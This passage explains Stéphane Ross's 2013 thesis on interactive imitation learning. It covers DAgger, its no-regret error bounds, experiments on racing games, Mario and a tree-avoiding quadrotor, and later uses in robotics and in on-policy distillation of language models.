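# Stéphane Ross's thesis "Interactive Learning for Sequential Decisions and Predictions" (2013)

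## The central problem: a learner that changes its own test data

*Interactive Learning for Sequential Decisions and Predictions* (2013) is Stéphane Ross's doctoral thesis from the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It deals with machine learning for tasks that require a long series of predictions, such as steering a car, where each prediction affects what the learner faces next. Ross defended the thesis on 3 June 2013, and the institute issued it that month as technical report CMU-RI-TR-13-24. His adviser, J. Andrew Bagnell, chaired the committee, which also included Geoffrey J. Gordon, Christopher G. Atkeson and John Langford of Microsoft Research.

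In sequential tasks, Ross writes in the thesis's abstract, the predictor and the process that generates its data are "inextricably intertwined". Ordinary supervised learning fits a predictor to a fixed set of examples with correct answers and assumes that later examples will be of the same kind. In a sequential task, the predictor's own mistakes lead it into situations that the training examples never covered, where it makes more mistakes. Ross's solution is interactive training, in which the learner acts and a teacher gives the right answers for the situations it gets into. His main method is a reduction, a proof that a way to solve an easier, well-understood problem can also be used to solve the harder one. The easier problem is no-regret online learning, in which a learner chooses repeatedly and does about as well, on average, as the best single choice in hindsight.

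Ross applies the method to imitation learning (copying a demonstrator), system identification (learning a model of how a machine responds to its controls) and structured prediction (predicting an answer with many interdependent parts, such as a label for every region of an image). He also applies it to model-free reinforcement learning and to choosing short lists of items such as news stories. The experiments include video games, a simulated helicopter and a real quadrotor that avoided trees in a forest using a single onboard camera. In the abstract, Ross also makes the stronger claim that without some interaction, no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in general.

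### What the learner minimises and what it should minimise

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller for the racing game Super Tux Kart that picks a steering angle five times a second. The controller follows a *policy*, a rule that maps what the learner observes, called the *state*, to an action. Here the state is the image on the screen and the action is a steering angle. The *teacher* supplies the correct answers, and in this case is a person who plays the game well. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one run. A lap gave them about 1,000 examples, so T for a lap is about 1,000.

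Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for each step spent off the road, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π over T steps. An imitation learner often cannot observe this cost, only the teacher's actions, so it minimises a substitute, the *loss* ℓ(s, π). In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if π and the teacher would act differently in state s, and 0 otherwise.

Which states come up depends on who is driving. The *induced distribution* of a policy, written d_π, is how often each state occurs, averaged over the T steps, when π does the driving. Write d_E for the distribution that the teacher (the "expert" in many papers) induces. Ross and colleagues' goal and the traditional method then look like this:

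- The goal: choose π to minimise the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_π.
- Behaviour cloning: choose π to minimise the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_E.

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, with no further contact with the teacher. The gap between d_E and d_π is the *train-test mismatch*. The standard guarantees of supervised learning require training and test examples to be independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). Low error on enough training examples then implies low error later. For a cloned policy, this guarantee applies only while the teacher keeps driving and doesn't cover the states the policy reaches on its own.

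The goal is also harder to compute because, unlike in behaviour cloning, the data change whenever the learner adjusts π. Ross and colleagues point out that this makes the problem non-convex even when the loss is convex, so a search that always goes downhill may end in a poor solution. The learner also has no formula for how the game responds to steering, so it can find out what d_π looks like only by running π and observing the result.

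### Telling the mismatch apart from other failures

Bagnell's tutorial *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) uses the same racing game. A linear rule, fitted to a recording of a person driving, maps images to steering angles. When the rule drives, it fails three or four times per lap on average.

Bagnell says the linear rule is perfectly adequate, and the best evidence for this is that a linear controller trained interactively later learned to stay on the track. Overfitting, where a predictor fits the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones, also seems an unlikely cause of the failures. The error on held-out examples from the teacher's driving was close to the training error, and the failures persisted with very large training sets. Ross and colleagues likewise saw no improvement from additional laps by the human driver, which were nearly all alike and contained little about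 how to recover from a mistake.

That leaves a change in the data between training and test, which the learner may or may not have caused. ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau used to steer a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon from the late 1980s, ran into both kinds. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes a network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. The network came to rely on the ditch, and when the van drove the road in the other direction, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. The learner did not cause that change, because any policy would have faced the same new view, and recordings made in the other direction could have supplied it in advance.

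In the racing game, the learned policy changes the images, while the track, camera and physics stay the same. If the teacher drove again, the old images would return. Suppose the policy errs with some small probability ε, as any learner will. After an error, the car is slightly off centre, the screen looks a little different from most training images, and another error is more likely than the first was. A second error takes the car nearer the edge, where the teacher hardly ever went. These are *compounding errors*. To distinguish them from other causes of bad driving, one can measure how often the policy disagrees with the teacher on fresh laps driven by the teacher, and then on laps driven by the policy. A policy that is too weak does badly even on its training laps, and an overfitted one does badly on the teacher's fresh laps. If the mismatch between training and test images is the cause,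 disagreement is low on the teacher's fresh laps and high on the policy's.

Pomerleau identified the problem in the first paper, *ALVINN*, presented in 1988. It describes a network that was trained on 1,200 simulated images of the road at many positions and angles, and then drove the van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned that a network trained on real driving must see how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as how to drive accurately. A person who drives down the middle never demonstrates that recovery. By 1990 Pomerleau had a remedy. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off, and computed the steering angle that would bring it back. Five minutes of human driving was then enough training for the van to drive itself at up to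 20 miles per hour.

The remedy works because an engineer can use the geometry of a road to produce both the new image and its correct answer. Few tasks allow this. The engineer must also guess well how far the van will stray. Bagnell objects to gathering data on every image that might ever come up, because there are far too many and perhaps no policy in the learner's class handles them all. The learner only needs to do well on average over the states that actually occur, but their distribution, d_π, is not known beforehand.

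### How much the mismatch can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Suppose a policy π disagrees with the teacher at a rate ε, measured on the teacher's states. Then

J(π) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

With independent decisions one would expect about Tε mistakes. The second factor of T enters as follows:

1. Let the learner and the teacher each drive from the same start, with the same luck. Until the learner first departs from what the teacher does, both are in the same states. Up to that point the learner is still on familiar ground, and ε describes its error rate correctly.
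2. Let ε_t be the error rate at step t on the teacher's states. The chance that the first departure happens at step t is at most ε_t. These rates average ε over T steps, so they add up to Tε, and the chance of any departure during the run is at most Tε.
3. After the first departure the training data give no guarantee about the learner's behaviour. Assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step where the teacher would have paid nothing. At most T steps remain, so a departure adds at most T.
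4. A chance of at most Tε, times a loss of at most T, gives T²ε.

The third step makes the bound pessimistic, and it depends on how the task counts costs. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan et al., 2019) reworks the proof for tasks where only final success or failure matters, such as grasping an object with a robot arm. A failed run then has a total cost of 1, however early it went wrong, and the bound drops to Tε. The bound grows quadratically only when costs keep accumulating after the mistake.

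*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020) states the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, since the total cost of a run can't exceed T. Once ε reaches 1/T, the bound is simply T, which holds for any learner. Over a lap of 1,000 decisions, this happens at an error rate of one in a thousand. The original theorem also assumes that the teacher always does the same thing in the same state. The 2020 paper's supplement extends the theorem to teachers who act partly at random, with ε now measuring the distance between the teacher's and the learner's action probabilities. Learning these probabilities from examples takes much more data than learning a fixed choice, so the extended bound is a loose guide.

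Within those limits, no general argument can improve on T²ε. Ross and Bagnell give an example in which the cloned policy's total cost is (1 − εT)·J(teacher) + T²ε. This is exactly the expected cost if the run goes wrong at the first step with probability εT and then incurs the full cost T, and otherwise goes as the teacher's would. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) report in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a task with three states is enough to make the bound tight.

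An older example, which Ross and colleagues credit to a 2006 workshop paper by Kääriäinen, shows the same growth when errors can occur at any time. A learner predicts a sequence one output at a time, using the previous output as its input. During training that input is always correct, and the learner errs at rate ε. At test time the input is the learner's own previous prediction. If outputs have two possible values, and a wrong input leads to a wrong output even when the learner makes no new error, then one error makes every later output wrong until a second error flips the sequence back.

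The output at step t is wrong if the learner has made an odd number of errors so far, which has probability (1 − (1−2ε)^t)/2. Adding this up over all T steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001 this comes to about 4.7. The hoped-for figure was Tε = 0.1, and the theorem's upper bound is T²ε = 10. Doubling the horizon to 200 doubles the hoped-for figure to 0.2 but raises the actual one to about 17.7, nearly four times as many. The example stays at roughly half the bound because its first error is equally likely to come early or late, so on average it spoils only about half the run. On very long sequences the growth slows, because second errors undo first ones and the learner ends up wrong half the time.

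### Measuring error where the learner goes

Now suppose that ε is the policy's error rate on its own states, those of d_π. Ross and colleagues prove that in this case

J(π) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε.

The new quantity u, the *recoverability constant*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Its exact definition uses the *cost-to-go*, which is the total cost expected from a given state and action until the end of the task. u is an upper limit on the difference between the cost-to-go of the wrong action and that of the teacher's action, with the teacher in control from the next step on in both cases. Ross and colleagues require this limit to hold in every state that the learned policy can reach, while Foster and colleagues define their version over all states.

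The proof replaces the teacher with the learner one step at a time. It compares runs in which the learner drives the first t steps and the teacher drives the rest, from t = 0, where the teacher drives throughout, to t = T, where the learner does. Raising t by one changes who chooses a single action, in a state that the learner's own driving has led to. If both would choose the same action there, the total cost does not change; otherwise it rises by at most u. The chance that they differ at a given step is the learner's error rate at that step on the states it reaches itself. Summed over T steps, the expected increase is at most uTε. The proof needs no worst-case assumption about a learner that has gone astray, because ε now includes its errors in those states too.

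How much this helps depends on the task. On a wide road with grass on both sides, turning the wheel the wrong way for a fifth of a second puts the car slightly off line, and a competent driver straightens it within a few steps. In this case, u is the loss over those few steps, whether the run has 100 decisions or 1,000. Super Tux Kart's Star Track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. If a fall ended the race and every remaining step counted as a failure, a single wrong turn near the edge could cause nearly T failures, and no teacher could recover from it. The actual game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which by itself makes a fall recoverable.

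With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound uTε limits the extra cost to 0.3 if u is 3, and to 10 if u is 100. The second figure is the same as for behaviour cloning. When u grows in proportion to T, uTε grows like T²ε, and the advantage over behaviour cloning is lost. Ross and colleagues expect u to stay small when the teacher, after a mistake, can return within a few steps to the kind of states it would have been in anyway. u is also at most 1 when the cost only counts disagreements with the teacher.

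The teacher's skill at recovering from mistakes determines u. A person can easily correct a car that is pointing at the verge, but a cloned policy may be unable to if its training data never showed a verge. The second theorem helps most on tasks like this, because u is small and errors compound severely.

The two bounds should not be compared as if ε were one number in both. In Kääriäinen's example the learner errs at a rate of 0.1% on the teacher's states, but 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps make 4.7% on its own. Putting the first figure into the second theorem would be a mistake. To get down to 0.1 mistakes per run the learner would need an error rate of 0.1% on sequences that already contain its own errors, and if its only input is a wrong previous output, that input may not hold enough information to name the right next one. (Foster and colleagues have since narrowed the gap between the two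 approaches from the other side, with a sharper analysis of behaviour cloning.)

The second theorem describes a desirable policy but not how to find it. The learner needs π to collect states from d_π, but retraining on those states produces a different policy, which visits different states. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the thesis's main algorithm, addresses this circularity by repeatedly collecting states with the current policy and retraining.

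## No-regret learning as the remedy

### Earlier attempts

Ross and Bagnell had proposed two ways around this circularity in 2010. In *forward training*, the learner trains a separate policy for each time step. It trains the first on what the teacher does at the start. Then it runs that policy for one step, hands control to the teacher, and trains the second policy on the teacher's actions in the resulting states. It repeats this up to step T. The states at any step depend only on policies already trained, so each policy's distribution of states is the same in use as in training, and the uTε bound applies. But a lap of Super Tux Kart would require about 1,000 policies, and the learner has no usable result until it has trained the last one. Forward training also doesn't work for tasks with no fixed length.

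Their other method, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), resembles SEARN, an algorithm from *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009). Both start with a policy that always takes the teacher's action and gradually replace it with a random mixture of learned policies. In each round of SMILe, the current mixture acts, and the learner trains a new policy to copy the teacher in the states that come up. The learner then moves a fraction α of the teacher's remaining probability to the new policy, so after n rounds the teacher chooses the action with probability (1−α)^n. At the end, the learner removes the teacher from the mixture and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

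The guarantees require tiny shares and therefore many rounds. For SEARN, *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) gives a share of 1/T³ and up to 2T³ ln T rounds, or more than nine million for T = 100. SMILe needs on the order of T² log T rounds.

Another weakness is that the policy trained on the least data about the learner's mistakes acts most often. Only the teacher acts in round 1, so the first policy in the mixture is an ordinary behaviour clone. With α = 0.1, the value Ross and Bagnell used in practice, the formula gives that clone about 11% of all decisions after 20 rounds, and the policy from round 20 only 1.5%.

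### How DAgger works

DAgger trains a single policy for all time steps and doesn't limit how much it changes between rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy on the task. In round 1 the teacher usually acts instead, because there is no trained policy yet.
2. Record what the teacher would do in every state visited. When the learner is acting, these answers go into the data but don't affect the run.
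3. Add the new pairs of states and answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

If a policy steers too close to the edge of the road, the next dataset contains the teacher's corrections for that situation. The older data keep later policies from getting worse at what earlier ones could do. After N rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

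The teacher can also act on a random fraction β of the steps while the learner collects data. The first few policies make many mistakes and may spend their time in states that a better policy would never visit. Occasional actions by the teacher can move them out of those states. β usually starts at 1, and it can then drop to 0 in round 2, which Ross and colleagues found often works best, or shrink by a constant factor each round. The theory only requires that the average of β over the rounds goes to zero.

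### Regret and the proof

In *online learning*, a learner makes a choice in each of N rounds and then sees that round's loss function, which assigns a loss to every possible choice. The loss functions can change arbitrarily between rounds, and an adversary may even pick them. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A *no-regret* method drives the average regret per round, γ_N, to zero as N grows.

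To apply this to imitation, let the choice in round i be a policy π_i, and define the loss function as

ℓ_i(π) = the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_{π_i}.

The states come from π_i alone, but the learner can compute ℓ_i for any policy because it has the teacher's answer in each of those states. The circularity arose because the learner's own behaviour determines the next loss function. That dependence does no harm here, since the guarantee of a no-regret method holds for any sequence of loss functions.

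DAgger's retraining step is a known online method called Follow-the-Leader, which always picks the choice that would have done best over all rounds so far. Suppose for simplicity that the learner always acts. The proof then goes as follows:

1. ℓ_i(π_i) is the loss of π_i on its own states. This is the quantity that the uTε theorem needs.
2. The best of the N policies does no worse than their average, so min ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i).
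3. By the definition of regret, that average is at most ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N is the average loss of the best fixed policy in the class over all N rounds.
4. Some policy in the sequence therefore has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states. If ℓ is the rate of disagreement with the teacher, or an upper bound on it, then J(π) ≤ J(teacher) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

For example, suppose the best fixed policy disagrees with the teacher in 2% of the collected states, so ε_N = 0.02, and the average regret is 0.01. With T = 100 and u = 1, the learned policy's total cost is at most 100 × 0.03 = 3 higher than the teacher's. With u = 10, the limit is 30, out of a possible 100.

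The guarantee holds for at least one policy in the sequence, though not necessarily the last one. Bagnell reports that the last policy is usually good enough in practice.

The theory requires far more rounds than people use. When the losses are *strongly convex*, meaning bowl-shaped with some minimum curvature everywhere, average regret falls roughly as 1/N, so about T rounds bring it down to 1/T. That assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, Ross and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of T² rounds, though they expect a sharper analysis to reduce this to about T. They ran 20 rounds for a lap of 1,000 decisions, where the theory requires somewhere between a thousand and a million.

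Letting the teacher act during data collection adds a term to the bound, because the states then come from a mixture of the teacher's and learner's policies. If β, the probability that the teacher acts at each step, halves each round and the task lasts T = 100 steps, the extra term is about 17/N times the largest possible loss, where N is the number of rounds. At N = 20 that is about 86% of the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees very little. The proof gives good reason to expect DAgger to work eventually, but the evidence that it works quickly comes from experiments.

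### Two video games and a forest

In Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues compared DAgger, SMILe and behaviour cloning on the Star Track, measuring the average number of falls per lap. All three methods fitted a linear rule to a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. DAgger and SMILe collected one lap of data per round for 20 rounds. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps of human driving. SMILe's mixture still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because it sometimes drew a bad policy at random. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. Since the methods had comparable amounts of data, the difference must come from which states the data covered and how each method used the data. The experiment didn't test whether the policy could drive on a new track.

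The Super Mario Bros. experiment does test new situations, because the game generated its stages at random. The teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each action. The learner used features of the recent screen images and its own last actions to choose which of four buttons to press. Each method collected 5,000 examples per round for 20 rounds. The score was the average distance Mario travelled before dying, finishing or running out of time, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

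The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings had no examples of Mario standing up against a wall, and the clone never learned what to do there. More recordings of the planner didn't help. Mario also got stuck at first when trained with the interactive methods, but these added the planner's actions for those positions to the data, and he learned to jump free.

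DAgger scored 2,980 when the planner stopped acting after round 1 and 3,030 when β halved each round, both about 70% of a stage. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's occasional actions helped because they freed Mario when he was stuck, which would otherwise fill the dataset with copies of one situation. When β shrank by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower and the score was still rising at round 20. DAgger also outscored SMILe and every setting of SEARN that they tried.

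In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) moved DAgger from simulation to a real 420-gram quadrotor, which they trained to avoid trees using one cheap camera. The quadrotor flew on a light tether at a constant forward speed, while a linear rule set its sideways velocity. A human pilot gave the corrections over three rounds. The table shows the average distance flown before a failure.

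| | Park, about 1 tree per 12 × 12 m | Dense forest, about 1 tree per 3 × 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | about 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Quadrotor, all failures | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Quadrotor, leaving out branches, leaves and trees outside the camera's view | about 120 m | 120 m |
| Human pilot | over 220 m without a failure | about 80 m, all failures |

The dense-forest flights used a newer quadrotor with a better camera, which probably helped it detect thin trees. Over 3.4 km of flying, including training, the quadrotor avoided more than 680 trees. In the dense forest it flew half as far between failures as a human pilot, so Bagnell was generous when he later described it as nearly as effective as one.

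In the park, 29.3% of failures came from the camera's narrow field of view and 31.7% from branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see. In a typical field-of-view failure, the quadrotor swerved around a tree, lost sight of it, met another tree, and swerved back into the first one. After round 1 it sometimes flew straight at large trees in plain view, but by round 3 it rarely did. Performance in the dense forest dipped slightly in round 2 before improving, which the theorem allows. Because these flights only compare rounds, they can't separate the benefit of corrections from the benefit of more data, and the kart experiment is better evidence on that point.

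### Where the premises can fail

The bound is only useful if ε_N is small, that is, if some policy in the class can match the teacher on the states that DAgger collects. The quadrotor's rule had almost no memory of past images, so more corrections could not make it account for a tree that had left the picture. In Mario, the planner used information that the learner never received. As Bagnell presents the theorem, either the supervised problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the policies imitates the teacher well. An engineer can recognize the first case by a high training error on the collected data, and can then try a richer policy or better sensors.

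The proof also requires a no-regret learner, and Follow-the-Leader isn't one for every kind of loss. Suppose a learner must pick a number x between −1 and 1, and the losses are 0.5x, then −x, x, −x and so on. The best choice so far jumps from one end to the other and loses 1 per round, when x = 0 would have lost nothing. The curvature of squared error prevents this, because the best choice so far is then an average of past targets, and the nth round can move it by only about 1/n. The linear rules in the kart and quadrotor experiments had this property, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Bagnell replies that many learners are stable and predict well anyway, and that DAgger has worked remarkably well with them. Relying on this is reasonable, but no proof supports it.

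Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, gives a condition for a stronger result, that each round's policy comes close to the best one for that round. Changing the policy changes the states it leads to, and the effect of this on the next round's loss must be small compared with the curvature of the loss. Penalising large weights adds curvature but makes the policy less flexible.

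The human teacher may be a bigger problem in practice. Because the learner was flying the quadrotor, the pilot had to steer without seeing any effect, and tended to turn too hard. Performance can drop quickly if the learner copies such turns. The pilot also reacted late when the quadrotor did something unexpected. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues added an on-screen line showing where the pilot's command would take the quadrotor, and let the pilot label recordings played at a third of normal speed.

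These aids may not be enough. Laskey had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations by remote control and then, in varying order, 40 more demonstrations and 40 sets of corrections on half-speed video of the robot's own attempts. The policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 sets of corrections about 40%. Five of the students then tried to label their own remote-control runs with the actions they had taken. The correlation between labels and actions was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. This was a small pilot study of one task, but it suggests that the corrections were poor data because people couldn't say accurately what they would have done. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, a 2022 survey by Celemin, Pérez-Dattari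 and colleagues, also lists inconsistent and mistaken teachers among the field's challenges, a difficulty that doesn't arise when the teacher is a planning program, as in Mario.

Letting a half-trained policy fly a real aircraft is also dangerous. The quadrotor's pilot could take over or force an emergency landing, so the data left out states near a crash. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

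### DAgger in robotics and language models since 2025

In current robot training, taking control, as the pilot did in emergencies, has become the normal way to give corrections. In the typical versions that *TILDE* (2026) describes, a person watches the robot work and takes control when it needs help. The recovery actions are added to a growing dataset, and the robot learns from them by behaviour cloning. This keeps DAgger's central idea, since the corrections start from situations that the robot got itself into, but the person no longer has to label every state. The person also feels the effect of each command, which removes the main difficulty in Laskey's study, and can prevent accidents. But small errors that the person lets pass go uncorrected, and the states after a takeover result from the person's actions rather than the robot's. The 2011 proof therefore doesn't apply directly, because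 its loss is measured over every state the learner visits.

Language models have the same mismatch. A model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, so the text is the state and the next token is the action. In ordinary *distillation*, a small student model trains on text written by a stronger teacher model, which amounts to behaviour cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher assesses every token. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, cites DAgger as an inspiration. The penalty on each token is the log of the student's probability for it minus the log of the teacher's. The average of this penalty over the student's choices is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

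Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on 400,000 teacher-written answers. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, the company estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written answers would have taken about two million of them and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The Qwen3 team measured a similar advantage over reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. On-policy distillation scored 74.4% on the same test using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning scored 67.6% using 17,920. NVIDIA later used on-policy distillation with more than ten specialised teachers to train its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

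Like DAgger, on-policy distillation trains the learner on states it reaches itself, using the teacher's judgement in each. The teacher is a program that can assess any text in one pass, so no human has to label the states. It doesn't keep DAgger's growing dataset, though. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines strictly on-policy training as training on states from the current student, which would exclude most of DAgger's stored data. Discarding old data doesn't in itself conflict with the theory, because Ross and colleagues' proof works with any no-regret method, including online gradient descent, which takes a single step on each round's loss and doesn't reuse it. The obstacle to applying the proof is again that neural networks' losses aren't convex.

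A weak student can also waste the teacher's effort by going wrong early and then writing a long, useless continuation. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, brought back β to deal with this. They trained small models to fix faults in real software, a task with many turns of searching, editing and running code. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was picked at random to act, and the teacher was picked less often as training went on. The teacher labelled every turn with its own action. This method is closer to DAgger than on-policy distillation is, though like on-policy distillation it collected a fresh batch each round.

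| Share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style training | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The lead over on-policy distillation is about 17 or 18 tasks out of 466, so chance could account for some of it, but the lead is similar for both students. Li and colleagues also measured the mismatch as the divergence between the smaller student and the teacher on text from the student's own runs. When the student trained on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while with DAgger-style training it stayed near 0.10.

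All of these methods rely on the teacher giving good advice in states that only a student would reach. Song and Zheng warn that a capable model can still mislead when it has to continue from a student's mistake. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, however, found that the teacher's guidance was closer to the ideal on students' wrong attempts than on their right ones, where it tended to be noisy. In terms of the 2011 theorem, u is large when the teacher can't recover from the student's mistakes, and then even a student that copies the teacher almost perfectly may do badly.

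## One argument for several problems: structured prediction, system identification and costs

The no-regret part of DAgger's proof applies to any learner whose outputs affect its later inputs, as long as something supplies the right answers for the inputs that come up. The table compares the five settings that Ross lists in the thesis's abstract and adds a row for imitation learning that takes costs into account. In the table, ε is the error of the best fixed policy or model on all the data collected, and the guarantees omit the regret term, which shrinks with more rounds.

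| Problem | What acts | State | Teacher | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The policy | What the learner observes | A person or planner | Cost at most uTε above the teacher's |
| Structured prediction | The predictor | The input and earlier predictions | Labelled data | At most Tε wrong labels on average |
| System identification | A controller planned from the learned model | The machine's condition | The machine's actual response | Near any controller that the exploration data cover well, if some model fits |
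| Imitation with costs | The policy | What the learner observes | The teacher's cost-to-go | Cost at most Tε above the teacher's, with ε in units of cost |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy | What the learner observes | The cost of the learner's own runs | Near any policy whose states resemble the exploration data |
| List prediction | The rule that picks items | The user or document, and the items picked so far | The measured value of each possible next item | About 63% of the best list's value |

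### Labelled data as the teacher

A program that reads handwriting can use the letter it has just predicted to help with the next one, since a *u* is likely after a *q*. Daumé, Langford and Marcu had treated such tasks as a simple form of imitation learning, and Ross and colleagues did the same in 2011. The state is the image of the current letter plus the previous prediction, and the action is the next prediction. The teacher is the labelled training set, which contains the correct letter for each position whatever the learner predicted before it. Corrections therefore need no extra labelling and don't suffer from a human pilot's errors. If the cost is the number of wrong letters, the constant u is at most 1.

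Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on about 6,600 handwritten words with over 52,000 characters. They split the words into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. A linear classifier read each word once from left to right. It got 82% of characters right when it judged each one separately. When it also received the previous letter as an input, it got 83.6% right if training had always supplied the correct letter, and 85.5% if DAgger had trained it with its own predictions as that input. DAgger therefore more than doubled the benefit of the extra input, from 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

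The mismatch does less harm in handwriting recognition than in the racing game. The classifier has 128 inputs for the pixels of the current character, which earlier mistakes can't change, and only 26 for the previous letter. Ross and colleagues use this to explain why SEARN did about as well as DAgger even with α = 1, where each new policy completely replaces the last. The same setting was unstable in Super Mario Bros., where Mario's actions determine much of what appears on the screen. With α = 0.1, SEARN and SMILe did significantly worse than DAgger on handwriting recognition.

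Labelling a photograph or a 3D scan is harder because the regions have no natural order and each one's label depends on its neighbours'. Programs usually fit a *graphical model*, which gives a probability to every possible labelling of all the regions together, and then search for a likely one. Exact search is usually too slow, so they use approximations such as *belief propagation*. In belief propagation, the program repeatedly computes the probabilities of each region's labels from the region's features and the messages from its neighbours, then sends those probabilities to the neighbours as a new message.

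In *Learning Message-Passing Inference Machines for Structured Prediction* (2011), Ross, Munoz and colleagues treated each message as a prediction. They dropped the probability model and trained a simple classifier to produce the messages directly, always using the region's true label as the target. Each message is an input to later ones, so the classifier again affects its own test data. If all regions update together, each pass over the scene is one step, and forward training needs only one classifier per pass. If each message takes effect immediately, the sequence grows with the number of regions, and they used DAgger to train one classifier for the whole sequence.

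The guarantee limits the average loss over all predictions in a run, but only the final labels matter, and in the worst case all the loss could fall on the last pass. Ross and colleagues therefore average each region's predictions over the passes. If the loss is convex, the averaged prediction's loss is at most the average loss of the separate predictions.

One experiment sorted the regions of photographs into ground, sky and five kinds of vertical surface. The DAgger-trained classifier got 64.7% of regions right, compared with 61.3% for a standard graphical model and 64.2% for the best earlier system. The earlier system, which used a more powerful type of classifier, scored slightly higher on a measure that weights all seven classes equally. On laser scans of outdoor scenes, an older method scored higher, with 98.5% against 98.0%. Overall, inference machines performed about as well as the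 best methods of the time.

The training order also mattered. *Backpropagation* can adjust the whole chain of predictions at once to improve the final labels, but it may get stuck in a poor solution. Starting from zero weights, it reached only 62.9% on the photographs. On the laser scans, Ross and colleagues also started it from DAgger's classifier, which raised accuracy from 97.95% to 98.07%.

### The machine's response as the teacher

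Engineers often design a controller by first fitting a model that predicts how the machine will respond to its controls, then computing the controller that would have the lowest cost if the model were right. The data for the model might come from watching an expert fly a helicopter. But the new controller flies differently from the expert and reaches states where the model is inaccurate. Planning with the model makes this worse, because the planner will steer towards a rarely visited state if the model underestimates its cost.

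The textbook remedy is to try the controls so thoroughly that the data reveal the true model. This assumes the *realizable* case, in which some model in the learner's class is exactly right. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the *agnostic* case, in which every available model may be wrong. Their version of DAgger repeats four steps:

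1. Plan a controller from the current model.
2. Collect new data, half from running this controller and half from an *exploration distribution*, a fixed source of states and actions such as an expert's flights.
3. Add the new data to all earlier data.
4. Fit a new model to the whole collection.

Each data point records a state, an action and the state that followed. The model learns to predict that following state, which is observed by running the machine, so nobody has to say what the controller should have done.

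Engineers had already used similar methods. In one that Abbeel and Ng published in 2005, the expert flies only in the first round, and the current controller collects all later data. The expert's share of the data keeps shrinking, so a model that can't fit everything will fit the expert's data less and less well. The even split in step 2 prevents this.

For the best controller π found in this way, and any other controller π′, Ross and Bagnell prove that

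J(π) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + cH(ε_model + γ_N).

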